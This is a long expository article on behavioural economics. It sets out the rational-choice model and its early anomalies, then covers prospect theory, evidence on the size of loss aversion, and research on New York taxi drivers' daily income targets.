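# Behavioural economics and rational-choice models: the empirical record and its use in policy and business

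## The rational-choice model and its first violations, 1937 to 1979

Behavioural economics compares the choices people make with the predictions of the rational-choice model, the standard model in economics, and builds other models where the two differ. The rational-choice model assumes that people have consistent preferences, update their beliefs correctly and pick the option that best serves those preferences. An anomaly is a repeated pattern of behaviour that this model does not predict. Governments now write tax letters and pension rules with anomalies in mind, and companies do the same when they lay out prices and checkout pages, so it matters how large each anomaly is and how reliably it occurs.

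Economists developed the rational-choice model between the late 1930s and the 1950s. The French economist Maurice Allais and the American political scientist Herbert Simon objected to it almost at once, and psychologists did so later. Most economists disregarded these objections until the late 1970s.

### What the model claims

The oldest part concerns time. In 1937 Paul Samuelson, then a young economist at Harvard, wrote down a rule for valuing a stream of future consumption: take its value in each period, shrink it by a constant factor for every period of waiting, and add up the results. In modern notation,

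U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀, c₁ and c₂ stand for consumption now, next year and the year after. The function u converts consumption into utility, a number for how much the person values it, and δ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. With δ at 0.9, something worth 100 today counts for 90 if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after. Because δ is constant, people in this model keep to their plans. Someone who prefers a larger payment in year 11 to a smaller one in year 10 will still prefer it when year 10 arrives, because the payments are still one year apart. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fiévet, 2022) shows that Samuelson was trying to measure utility rather than describe patience, and that his treatment of time was a by-product.

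For risk, the rule is expected utility: a gamble is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the money won. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as the utility of $25 for certain. This person would swap the gamble, whose average payout is $50, for any sure sum above $25. This preference is called risk aversion, and it is rational under the model.

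In the 1947 edition of their book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern added a set of axioms behind the older expected-utility formula. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses a tidier set that the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1952. Preferences must be complete (the person can rank any two options), transitive (whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C), continuous (a technical condition) and independent. Independence means that if you prefer gamble p to gamble q, you also prefer "p with some probability, otherwise r" to "q with the same probability, otherwise r", whatever r may be. The r part is identical on both sides, so it should not affect the comparison.

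A person's preferences meet these axioms if and only if the person chooses as the expected-utility formula predicts. A critic can therefore refute expected utility with a well-designed pair of choices, without knowing the person's utility numbers.

Some uncertain outcomes, such as the success of a new business or next month's weather, don't come with stated odds. Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. A person who meets his axioms acts on personal probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. The rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags 89 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so a positive result means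 about a 9% chance of having the disease. The model assumes that people estimate such probabilities correctly, at least on average.

Complete and transitive preferences can be selfish or altruistic. Economists usually add the assumption of self-interest, that only a person's own money or consumption enters the utility function u, because it gives sharp predictions.

When several people's choices interact, the model predicts an equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950 as a situation where each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others do. For example, two shops might earn 10 each if both keep prices high and 5 each if both cut them. If only one cuts, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each shop earns more by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and earn 5.

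### Friedman's "as if" defence

People do not do these calculations when they shop, as critics pointed out from the start. Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that this did not matter. Cambridge University Press, which later published a volume of commentary under the same title, describes the essay as the most cited, influential and controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics.

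Friedman used examples to make his argument. A ball dropped from a roof falls as if in a vacuum, although the air pressure is nowhere near zero, but a feather does not. Measuring the air pressure will not show whether an object falls this way, so you have to drop it and time it. Leaves sit on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, though leaves seek nothing. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and we trust that description because he would not be an expert if his shots did not come out roughly that way. Friedman held that firms likewise behave as if they calculated the most profitable price, because whatever drives managers' decisions (habit, even chance), firms that happen to land near the profitable choice grow and the others lose resources.

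Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by how accurately it predicts the things it is meant to explain. He dismissed the practice of asking businessmen how they set their prices, comparing it to asking octogenarians the secret of long life. He considered complaints about unrealistic assumptions largely irrelevant unless the critic could show that a different theory predicts better over as wide a range.

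The argument from survival works better for firms than for households. A shop that misprices its stock may close, but someone who saves too little for old age has less money and remains a consumer. Friedman also conceded that the best evidence for profit maximisation, its long record of successful use, was scattered through countless papers and extremely hard to document. Still, his standard was fair, and it applies to both sides. Under it, a theory can't be rejected because people don't do algebra, but it can be rejected if it gets their choices wrong.

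### The Allais paradox and Ellsberg's urns

An example of exactly that was already in circulation when Friedman's essay appeared. Allais devised it around a conference on risk in Paris in 1952. His sums were 100 million and 500 million francs; experimenters later turned them into 1 million and 5 million dollars. Choose between these two:

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million, a 1% chance of nothing

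Now choose between these:

- C: an 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A over B and D over C, and each choice looks sensible on its own. B pays 1.39 million on average, but A carries no risk of winning nothing. D offers almost the same odds as C and a prize five times larger.

Put the choices into the formula. Preferring A to B means

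u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and, after subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides,

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and, after subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides,

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other. No utility numbers, however risk-averse the person, can produce A and D together. Savage had picked them himself when he first met the problem. He then laid the gambles out as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which shows where independence comes in:

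| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the two problems are identical. Savage decided that his choice of D had been a mistake and changed it.

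Allais thought that a prudent and fully reasonable person may choose A and D. Mongin went through the record of the Paris conference and concludes that Allais was making a claim about "the rational man" rather than "the real man". Economists mostly remember him as having refuted expected utility as a description of behaviour, but that reading took over only in the late 1970s, when it helped to motivate prospect theory and other rivals to expected utility.

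Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". Two of those studies help explain why. John Conlisk (1989) gave students the Allais questions in several forms, and Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) put them to a representative sample of the Dutch population.

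| Experiment | People | Top prize | Fits expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, basic version | 236 | millions, hypothetical | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, gamble split into three steps | 212 | millions, hypothetical | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot | 49 | about $44, real | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 401 | millions, hypothetical | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
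| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 524 | about $28, real | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |

Across the whole collection, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing the gambles as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in steps or as frequencies, raises the share choosing A and D by roughly 13 percentage points. Making the money hypothetical adds about 10, although that estimate becomes less certain once they allow for similarities between results from the same research team. Larger prizes, including real ones, also make the pattern more common. Similarly, Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural economics, and Alex Imas write in Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better* that they know of no published laboratory finding that failed to hold up simply because the stakes were raised.

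When experimenters gave gamble B equal chances of the top prize and of nothing, such as 10% each, instead of Allais's 10% and 1%, people often made the opposite error and chose B and C. In Chris Starmer's 1992 experiment, 27% chose B and C, while 9% chose A and D. Choosing B and C violates independence as much as choosing A and D. The direction and number of violations vary, but this fragility does not show that expected utility was right.

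Another of Allais's examples, the common ratio effect, is the subject of a 2026 dispute. People who prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 often prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues worried that paired choices mislead when people choose with some randomness, so they asked for valuations instead and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation test is itself biased. They apply a stricter paired-choice test to existing data and find the effect still highly prevalent. The effect therefore seems to survive, but some of the evidence for it depends on assumptions about how much randomness there is in people's choices.

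Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment challenges Savage's extension of expected utility theory to unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than black. Because yellow appears in both options of the second bet, the second preference implies the opposite, so no set of personal probabilities fits both. In Ellsberg's two-urn version, people prefer drawing from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls to drawing from one with 100 in an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, as well as disliking risk.

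### Simon and the option that is good enough

Simon studied how people reach decisions, a question Friedman had dismissed as irrelevant. The standard model requires a person to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and know the odds. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that anyone can do this in a situation of any complexity. He proposed starting from the information and computing power that people actually have, an approach he named bounded rationality in 1957.

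Simon's main example is a house sale. The owner sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, which psychologists call an aspiration level. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner takes the first satisfactory one. Simon called this satisficing. The level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't, so the house eventually sells. Satisficing can save a huge amount of effort. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, but he examined fewer than 100.

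Satisficing was hard to turn into predictions. If a shopper buys the third jacket she tries on, the theory's explanation is that it met her aspiration level and the first two did not. But the same explanation would apply if she had bought the first or the fifth. Unless the researcher knows beforehand what her aspiration level is and the order in which she will look, no purchase can contradict the theory. Simon acknowledged the problem, writing that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

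In Simon's house-sale example, where offers come in a known order, a satisficer and an optimiser may behave identically. The satisficer sets an acceptance price and takes an offer above it. As Simon's own appendix shows, a perfectly rational seller does the same, setting each day's price equal to what the seller can expect to get by waiting. If tomorrow is the last day and tomorrow's offer will be $12,000 or $18,000 with equal chance, today's rational price is $15,000. To tell the two kinds of seller apart, one has to know the odds they face. Simon replied that real sellers don't know those odds. They start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust.

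Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, give two reasons why mainstream theory was slow to adopt Simon's ideas. His work lacked the optimisation and axioms that economists normally used. Satisficing also becomes ordinary maximisation once you count the cost of searching as part of utility, as George Stigler did in 1961.

Formal models of satisficing now exist. In Mauro Papi's 2012 model, a person goes through menus until an option beats a reference point, and otherwise picks the best option seen so far. An experimenter who can observe the order of the menus can test this. In an October 2025 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Thaler and Imas nonetheless argued that we lack good satisficing models and so don't know how their predictions differ from those of maximising. That seems too harsh on the theorists, but about right as a description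 of what an applied economist can use.

### Preference reversals

A person with stable but unusual preferences could make the choices Allais described. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a result that looked harder to reconcile with the rational-choice model. They offered people pairs of gambles with about the same average payout. In a typical pair, a safe bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and a long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise in each case. Many people chose the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, they put a higher price on the long shot.

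Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. If those prices reflect what each bet is worth to them, the long shot is as good as $5, $5 is better than $3, and $3 is as good as the safe bet. By transitivity, they should prefer the long shot, which contradicts their choice. If preferences depend on whether people are asked for a choice or a price, it is not clear that there is any single ranking for the model to use.

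The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe the psychologists' finding of preference reversal. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed alternative explanations for the earlier results. Subjects might have had no money at stake, been confused, or overstated their selling prices out of a bargaining habit. They might also have expected deception because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid real money and, to deal with the bargaining habit, asked some subjects for a cash equivalent instead of a selling price.

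The reversals persisted, and were more frequent with real money than without, though that comparison depends on how one counts a reversal. This evidence is unusually persuasive because Grether and Plott had set out to get the opposite result and published what they found.

One technical explanation remained that would preserve stable preferences, though not expected utility. Experimenters usually get honest prices by drawing a random offer and buying the gamble if the offer exceeds the subject's stated price. Charles Holt pointed out in 1986 that this rewards honesty only for someone who satisfies independence, so a reversal might violate independence, as Allais's choices do, without violating transitivity. Collins and James (2015) add that Grether, working with James Cox, reduced the frequency of reversals in 1996. Thaler and Imas still replicated the basic effect for their 2025 book, according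 to the Markus' Academy summary.

### How to read the experiments

Laboratory gambles are only one kind of evidence about how people choose. To test policies, researchers usually run randomised trials, in which they assign people to groups at random, change one thing for one group, and compare the outcomes. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the change.

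The size of such a gap can sound very different depending on whether it is given in percentage points or as a percentage. In Conlisk's experiments, 43.6% of people chose A and D in the basic version and 10.8% did in the three-step version, a fall of 33 percentage points, or 75%. The two figures differ much more when the behaviour is rare. A letter that raises a response rate from 1% to 2% doubles the rate, but one more person in a hundred responds.

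To compare outcomes measured in different units, researchers use the effect size d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If people save an average of £200 a month with a standard deviation of £150, a programme that raises the average to £215 has d = 0.1. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A programme with a small d can still be worthwhile if it costs very little and reaches millions of people.

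Publication bias is the tendency for positive or significant results to be published more often than others. "Significant" normally means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in twenty. Suppose a reminder raises attendance by 2 percentage points, and many small trials test it, each with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points. Only trials that show a rise of about 6 points or more will be significant. If journals publish only those trials, then even without any cheating, every published estimate will be at least about three times the true effect.

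Finally, a model can fit old data without predicting new data. Friedman distinguished the facts used to build a hypothesis from those used to test it. The distinction matters because a model with enough adjustable parts can match almost anything after the event. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure, which Giarlotta and Petralia describe, that penalises this flexibility. It takes the share of observations a theory gets right and subtracts the share of all possible outcomes the theory allows. Expected utility allows two of the four possible answers to Allais's questions, A with C or B with D. In Conlisk's pilot with small real prizes, it scores 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40. In his version with hypothetical millions, it scores 0.496 − 0.50, or −0.004, which is no better than guessing.

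## Prospect theory and choice under risk since 1979

Friedman had challenged critics of the standard model to produce a theory that predicts better. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered one for choices between gambles. Like expected utility, prospect theory adds up weighted values, but it assigns values to gains and losses instead of total wealth, and its weights differ from the probabilities.

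### Gains and losses from a reference point

Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine they had been given 1,000 Israeli pounds and to choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. In that group, 84% took the sure 500. Another group imagined they had been given 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% took the gamble.

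Counting the initial gift, both problems offer a choice between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Someone who cared only about final wealth would answer both the same way. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here their wealth after receiving the gift.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman wrote the value of an outcome as

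v(x) = x^α for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λx^β for a loss of x

The exponents α and β are below 1, so each extra dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. Winning 1,000 is therefore less than twice as good as winning 500, which favours the sure gain, while losing 1,000 is less than twice as bad as losing 500, which favours the gamble. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2 and the exponents are equal, losing $10 counts twice as much as winning $10.

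### Weighting the probabilities

Most people care more about going from a 99% chance to certainty than about going from 10% to 11%. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimate for gains was 0.61. At that value, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 10% chance 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42, a 90% chance 0.71 and a 99% chance 0.91. For losses the median was 0.69, which distorts probabilities slightly less.

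The 1979 version of the theory weighted each probability separately, so it could rate a gamble above a sure amount larger than any of its prizes. Suppose a lottery has ten prizes, all just under $100 and each with a 10% chance. If each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, the weights add up to 1.9, and the lottery looks better than a sure $100. Kahneman and Tversky had assumed that people spot and discard such options before they start weighing. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, solves the problem with an idea from the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler. It ranks gains from best to worst and gives the best prize the weight of its own probability. Each lower prize gets the weight of the chance of winning that prize or better, minus the weight of the chance of winning something better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. For a gamble that has only gains, the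 weights now add up to 1.

In Allais's gamble B, which offers a 10% chance of 5 million and an 89% chance of 1 million, the 5 million gets a weight of w(0.10), or 0.19, and the 1 million gets w(0.99) − w(0.10), or 0.73. Lowering the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% reduces the weight by 0.09, while lowering it from 11% to 10%, as in the choice between C and D, reduces it by only 0.01. Because of this difference, the theory can allow for people who choose both A and D.

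The 1992 estimates do not predict that choice, though. With α at 0.88, 5 million is worth about four times as much as 1 million, so B has a much higher value than A. The formula predicts the choice of both A and D only if α is below about 0.24. Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on sums of $400 or less, so it would be surprising if the same estimates worked for millions.

Those estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat fee and chose between gambles and sure sums over three sessions. Their median answers show the theory's most distinctive prediction, a fourfold pattern:

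| Gamble | Average outcome | Sure sum the students found equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students favoured gambles with a small chance of a gain, as lottery players do, and would overpay to remove a small risk of loss, as buyers of insurance do. They were cautious when a gain was likely but took risks to avoid a likely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Individual answers were inconsistent, however. When the same gamble was repeated in a later session, the correlation between a student's two answers averaged only 0.55.

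### A worked example

Consider an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, with both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25, the 1992 medians.

- The win is worth 110^0.88 = 62.6.
- The loss is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5.
- An even chance gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss.
- The gamble is worth 0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −32.5.

Refusing the gamble leaves the person at the reference point, which has a value of 0. So although the gamble pays $5 on average, this person refuses it and would even pay about $21 to avoid having to take it.

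Nearly all of this comes from loss aversion. With λ at 1, the gamble would be worth +0.2, and the person would accept. With λ at 2.25, the formula requires a possible win of $274 to make up for a possible loss of $100, whereas the students asked for $202. The two figures can differ because medians taken separately need not reproduce the median choice, but the gap is a reason to treat the formula's output as approximate.

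### Rabin's calibration argument

Ordinary risk aversion over total wealth can explain the same refusal only if utility curves far more sharply than a square-root function. Someone with $20,000 and square-root utility would value this gamble at $4.86, almost its full average of $5, and accept. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed what such sharp curvature implies.

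Suppose a person would refuse a 50-50 gamble to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth. Then winning $110 must add less utility than losing $100 would remove. A risk-averse person's utility per dollar never rises with wealth, so a dollar at the top of this $210 range must be worth less than 100/110, or 91%, of a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210, so if this person became $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth now.

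If one unit is the value of a dollar to this person today, the next $210 adds at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 191, then 174 and so on. The total never exceeds 2,310, however rich the person becomes. Each dollar becomes more valuable as the person loses money, so a loss of $1,680 takes away more than 2,310 units. This person must therefore refuse any 50–50 gamble that risks $1,680, however large the prize. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the figure to $1,000.

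Almost nobody is that cautious. Under prospect theory, the person in the worked example would risk $1,000 for a chance to win $2,740, because losses outweigh gains by the same factor, λ, at every scale.

The argument applies only if the person would refuse the small gamble over a wide range of wealth, so it doesn't apply to someone who refuses it only when poor. It also doesn't refute the axioms of expected utility. The axioms don't specify what an outcome is, so an economist can keep them and apply utility to changes in wealth instead of total wealth. But an economist who does this has already accepted the reference point, which is most of what Kahneman and Tversky proposed.

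### The 19-country replication

The 1979 experiments were small, with between 64 and 141 people answering each problem. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. With all countries pooled, 94% of the items replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts (pairs of problems that together reveal a departure from expected utility).

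The failed contrast was meant to show that preferences reverse when gains become losses. People split evenly on both versions, so they showed no overall preference that could reverse. Two other contrasts of this kind also failed in some countries, which makes the reversal the least reliable of the 1979 findings.

In 77% of the single-country results, the effect was smaller than in the 1979 study, and in 81% it was statistically significant in the original direction.

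Prospect theory could account for 91% of the answers to the paired problems, and expected utility for 44%. Part of that gap arises because prospect theory is more flexible. By this count, it allows three of the four possible answers to each pair, and expected utility allows two. Selten's penalty for flexibility subtracts the share of possible answers a theory allows, so prospect theory scores 0.91 − 0.75 = 0.16 and expected utility scores 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06. This reduces prospect theory's lead from 47 percentage points to 22. The money was hypothetical, which tends to favour prospect theory, at least on Allais's questions.

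Prospect theory's general pattern has held up better than its original parameter estimates. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering all the theory's parameters except loss aversion. (A meta-analysis pools many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones.) The average exponents of the value function were about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, compared with 0.88 for both in 1992. Insensitivity to changes in probability was almost universal, but its size varied widely, and recorded differences between studies explained only about a fifth of this variation.

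The best predictor of the estimates was how the experimenters asked the question. For example, people's value functions look straighter when they work down a list of choices than when they compare two gambles at a time. Prospect theory doesn't explain this, which is one reason for the rival view that people are coping with complexity rather than expressing a taste for or against risk.

### How large is loss aversion?

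The 19-country study did not measure λ. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Kahneman considered loss aversion "our most useful contribution to the study of decision making", yet for decades researchers based their estimates of its size on those 25 students. Financial economists were still using 2.25 for λ in their simulations almost thirty years later.

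In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean loss aversion coefficient was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary much more. In their 2021 working paper, the raw estimates range from 0.04 to above 23, and about 94% are above 1.

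A few extremely loss-averse people can raise an average considerably. In 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median λ across individuals, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A figure around 1.7 or 1.8 is probably a better guess for a typical person than 2.25.

Two earlier meta-analyses, which Brown and colleagues discuss, gave lower averages. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) covered 109 estimates from 33 studies of how shoppers choose between brands, and got 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the statistical model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) used only published experiments on gambles that mixed gains and losses, and only those with raw data they could reanalyse, which left 19 data sets. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to each and found an average of 1.31.

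To see how much these differences matter, take the formula from the worked example and ask how large a win would make up for an even chance of losing $100:

| λ | Origin of the figure | Win required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no loss aversion | $109 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | $148 |
| 1.73 | Neumann and Böckenholt, higher figure | $203 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | $234 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | $274 |

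Every positive finding in the table implies that people refuse the $110 gamble, but the findings differ by a factor of almost two on how much the gamble must offer before someone accepts. Walasek and colleagues used a more uniform method, while Brown and colleagues had far more data, including 20 papers that were unpublished when they collected it. Publication bias is hard to rule out. The most precise estimates cluster between 1 and 2, and very few estimates, precise or not, fall below 1. Journals may have been less willing to publish results below 1, or such results may be rare.

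### Is loss aversion general?

Researchers disagree about whether people are generally loss averse, even though estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient average well above 1. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) argued that researchers had kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence to the contrary. They held that losses outweigh gains in some settings but not in others, and that research should identify which. The Journal of Consumer Psychology published their article in 2018 with a set of replies. David Gal was blunter in a Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, where he wrote that price rises do not affect shoppers more than price cuts do, and that "you will lose out" persuades people no better than "you will gain".

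Simonson and Kivetz (2018), replying in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called the conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in a reply also titled *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, pointed out that the status quo is not always a neutral reference point and that a person may use more than one reference point at once. In such cases, an experimenter may label as a gain something that the person sees as an escape from a loss.

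Some of the disagreement comes from experimental design. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), Walasek and Stewart offered people 50–50 gambles and varied only the range of the amounts. When possible gains ran up to $40 and losses up to $20, as in many standard experiments, people looked loss-averse. When both had the same range, the loss aversion disappeared. People may have been judging each amount by its rank among the gains or losses on offer. In the first case, a $15 loss is among the largest losses, while a $15 gain is fairly ordinary.

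Loss aversion also depends on the size of the stakes. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion with several large samples in a 2020 paper, which is covered in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) obtained the same result with the original procedure. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 people, where they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

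These results count against a universal λ of about 2, but they do not show that loss aversion is a fallacy, because it reappears with larger stakes and in most published estimates. More than four-fifths of the studies in the 2021 working paper used money as the reward, so their average is little help in assessing Gal's marketing examples, which concern the wording of advertisements.

People also differ in how they weigh losses against gains. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Review of Economic Studies, posted March 2026), Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,524 people in total. In one, 500 participants at a university laboratory in San Diego said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents.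 Loss-averse people should offer less work at the uncertain rate, because 10 cents would feel like a loss. People who weigh gains more heavily than losses, whom the researchers call gain-seeking, should offer more.

Among the 453 people whose answers fitted the model, 71% were classified as loss-averse and 29% as gain-seeking, with a median λ of 1.66. The individual estimates were imprecise, so only 39% were clearly loss-averse and 11% clearly gain-seeking. The other half could not be distinguished from people who weigh gains and losses equally. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also cite Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, who found an average of 22% gain-seekers across earlier laboratory studies but up to 59% in the general population. About half of the studies behind the 1.955 average used university samples, so that figure may overstate loss aversion in the wider public.

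The experiment then tested Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's 2006 proposal that the reference point is what people expect to get. Participants now had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The $20 was much more likely than nothing in one condition and much less likely in the other. In the standard model this should not change how much people work, since work pays only in the other half of cases. But they offered roughly 26% more work when the $20 was likely, as if expecting a good sum made a small one feel like a loss. Loss-averse people responded more strongly, though the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seekers should have offered less work, but they responded in the predicted direction in only one of the two experiments.

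### Taxi drivers and daily targets

New York taxi drivers provide a test of the same idea outside the laboratory. A driver typically leased a cab for a shift at a fixed fee, kept the fares and decided when to go home. Some days were busier than others, and a busy day was a poor guide to the next. The standard model therefore predicts long hours on good days and short hours on bad ones. A driver with a daily income target would do the opposite, because falling short of the target feels like a loss, and losses weigh more than gains above it.

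In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used three sets of drivers' trip logs to compare hours worked with average hourly earnings. In two of the three sets, drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour. For inexperienced drivers, 10% higher hourly earnings went with about 10% fewer hours, as would be expected if they stopped work on reaching a fixed income target. The researchers calculated that drivers could have earned about 5% more by working the same hours every day, and about 10% more by shifting hours from bad days to good ones.

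Their method was vulnerable to errors in recorded hours. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so if a driver writes down ten hours after working eight, the recorded day is too long and the calculated wage too low. Such mistakes create a spurious negative relationship between hours and wages. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the earnings of other drivers on the same day. Henry Farber, a labour economist at Princeton, objected that earnings also vary within a shift, so a daily average is not what a driver considers when deciding whether to stop.

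In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber instead studied whether taxi drivers stopped work after each trip. Using trip sheets from about 20 drivers, he found that the chance of stopping depended mainly on hours worked so far that day, and that income had little effect. This looks more like the effect of tiredness than of an income target. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he explicitly allowed for a target, but his estimate of it varied so much from day to day, even for the same driver, that it was of little use for predicting when anyone would stop.

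Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's data in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011). Following Kőszegi and Rabin, they set each driver's targets for income and hours at what the driver could expect. In their model, drivers work until they have reached both targets, and they reach the income target first on a good day and the hours target first on a bad one. The data fitted this, as stopping depended on hours when early earnings were above expectations and on income when they were below. Farber had averaged over both kinds of day, which could have hidden the effect of income.

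The city's electronic meters then gave researchers records of every trip, in place of samples of paper sheets. Farber (2015) used five years of these records in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* and found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, as the standard model predicts. He also tested the popular explanation that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers hit their earnings targets early and go home. There were fewer taxis in the rain, but drivers' hourly earnings were no higher, so they could not have been reaching their targets sooner.

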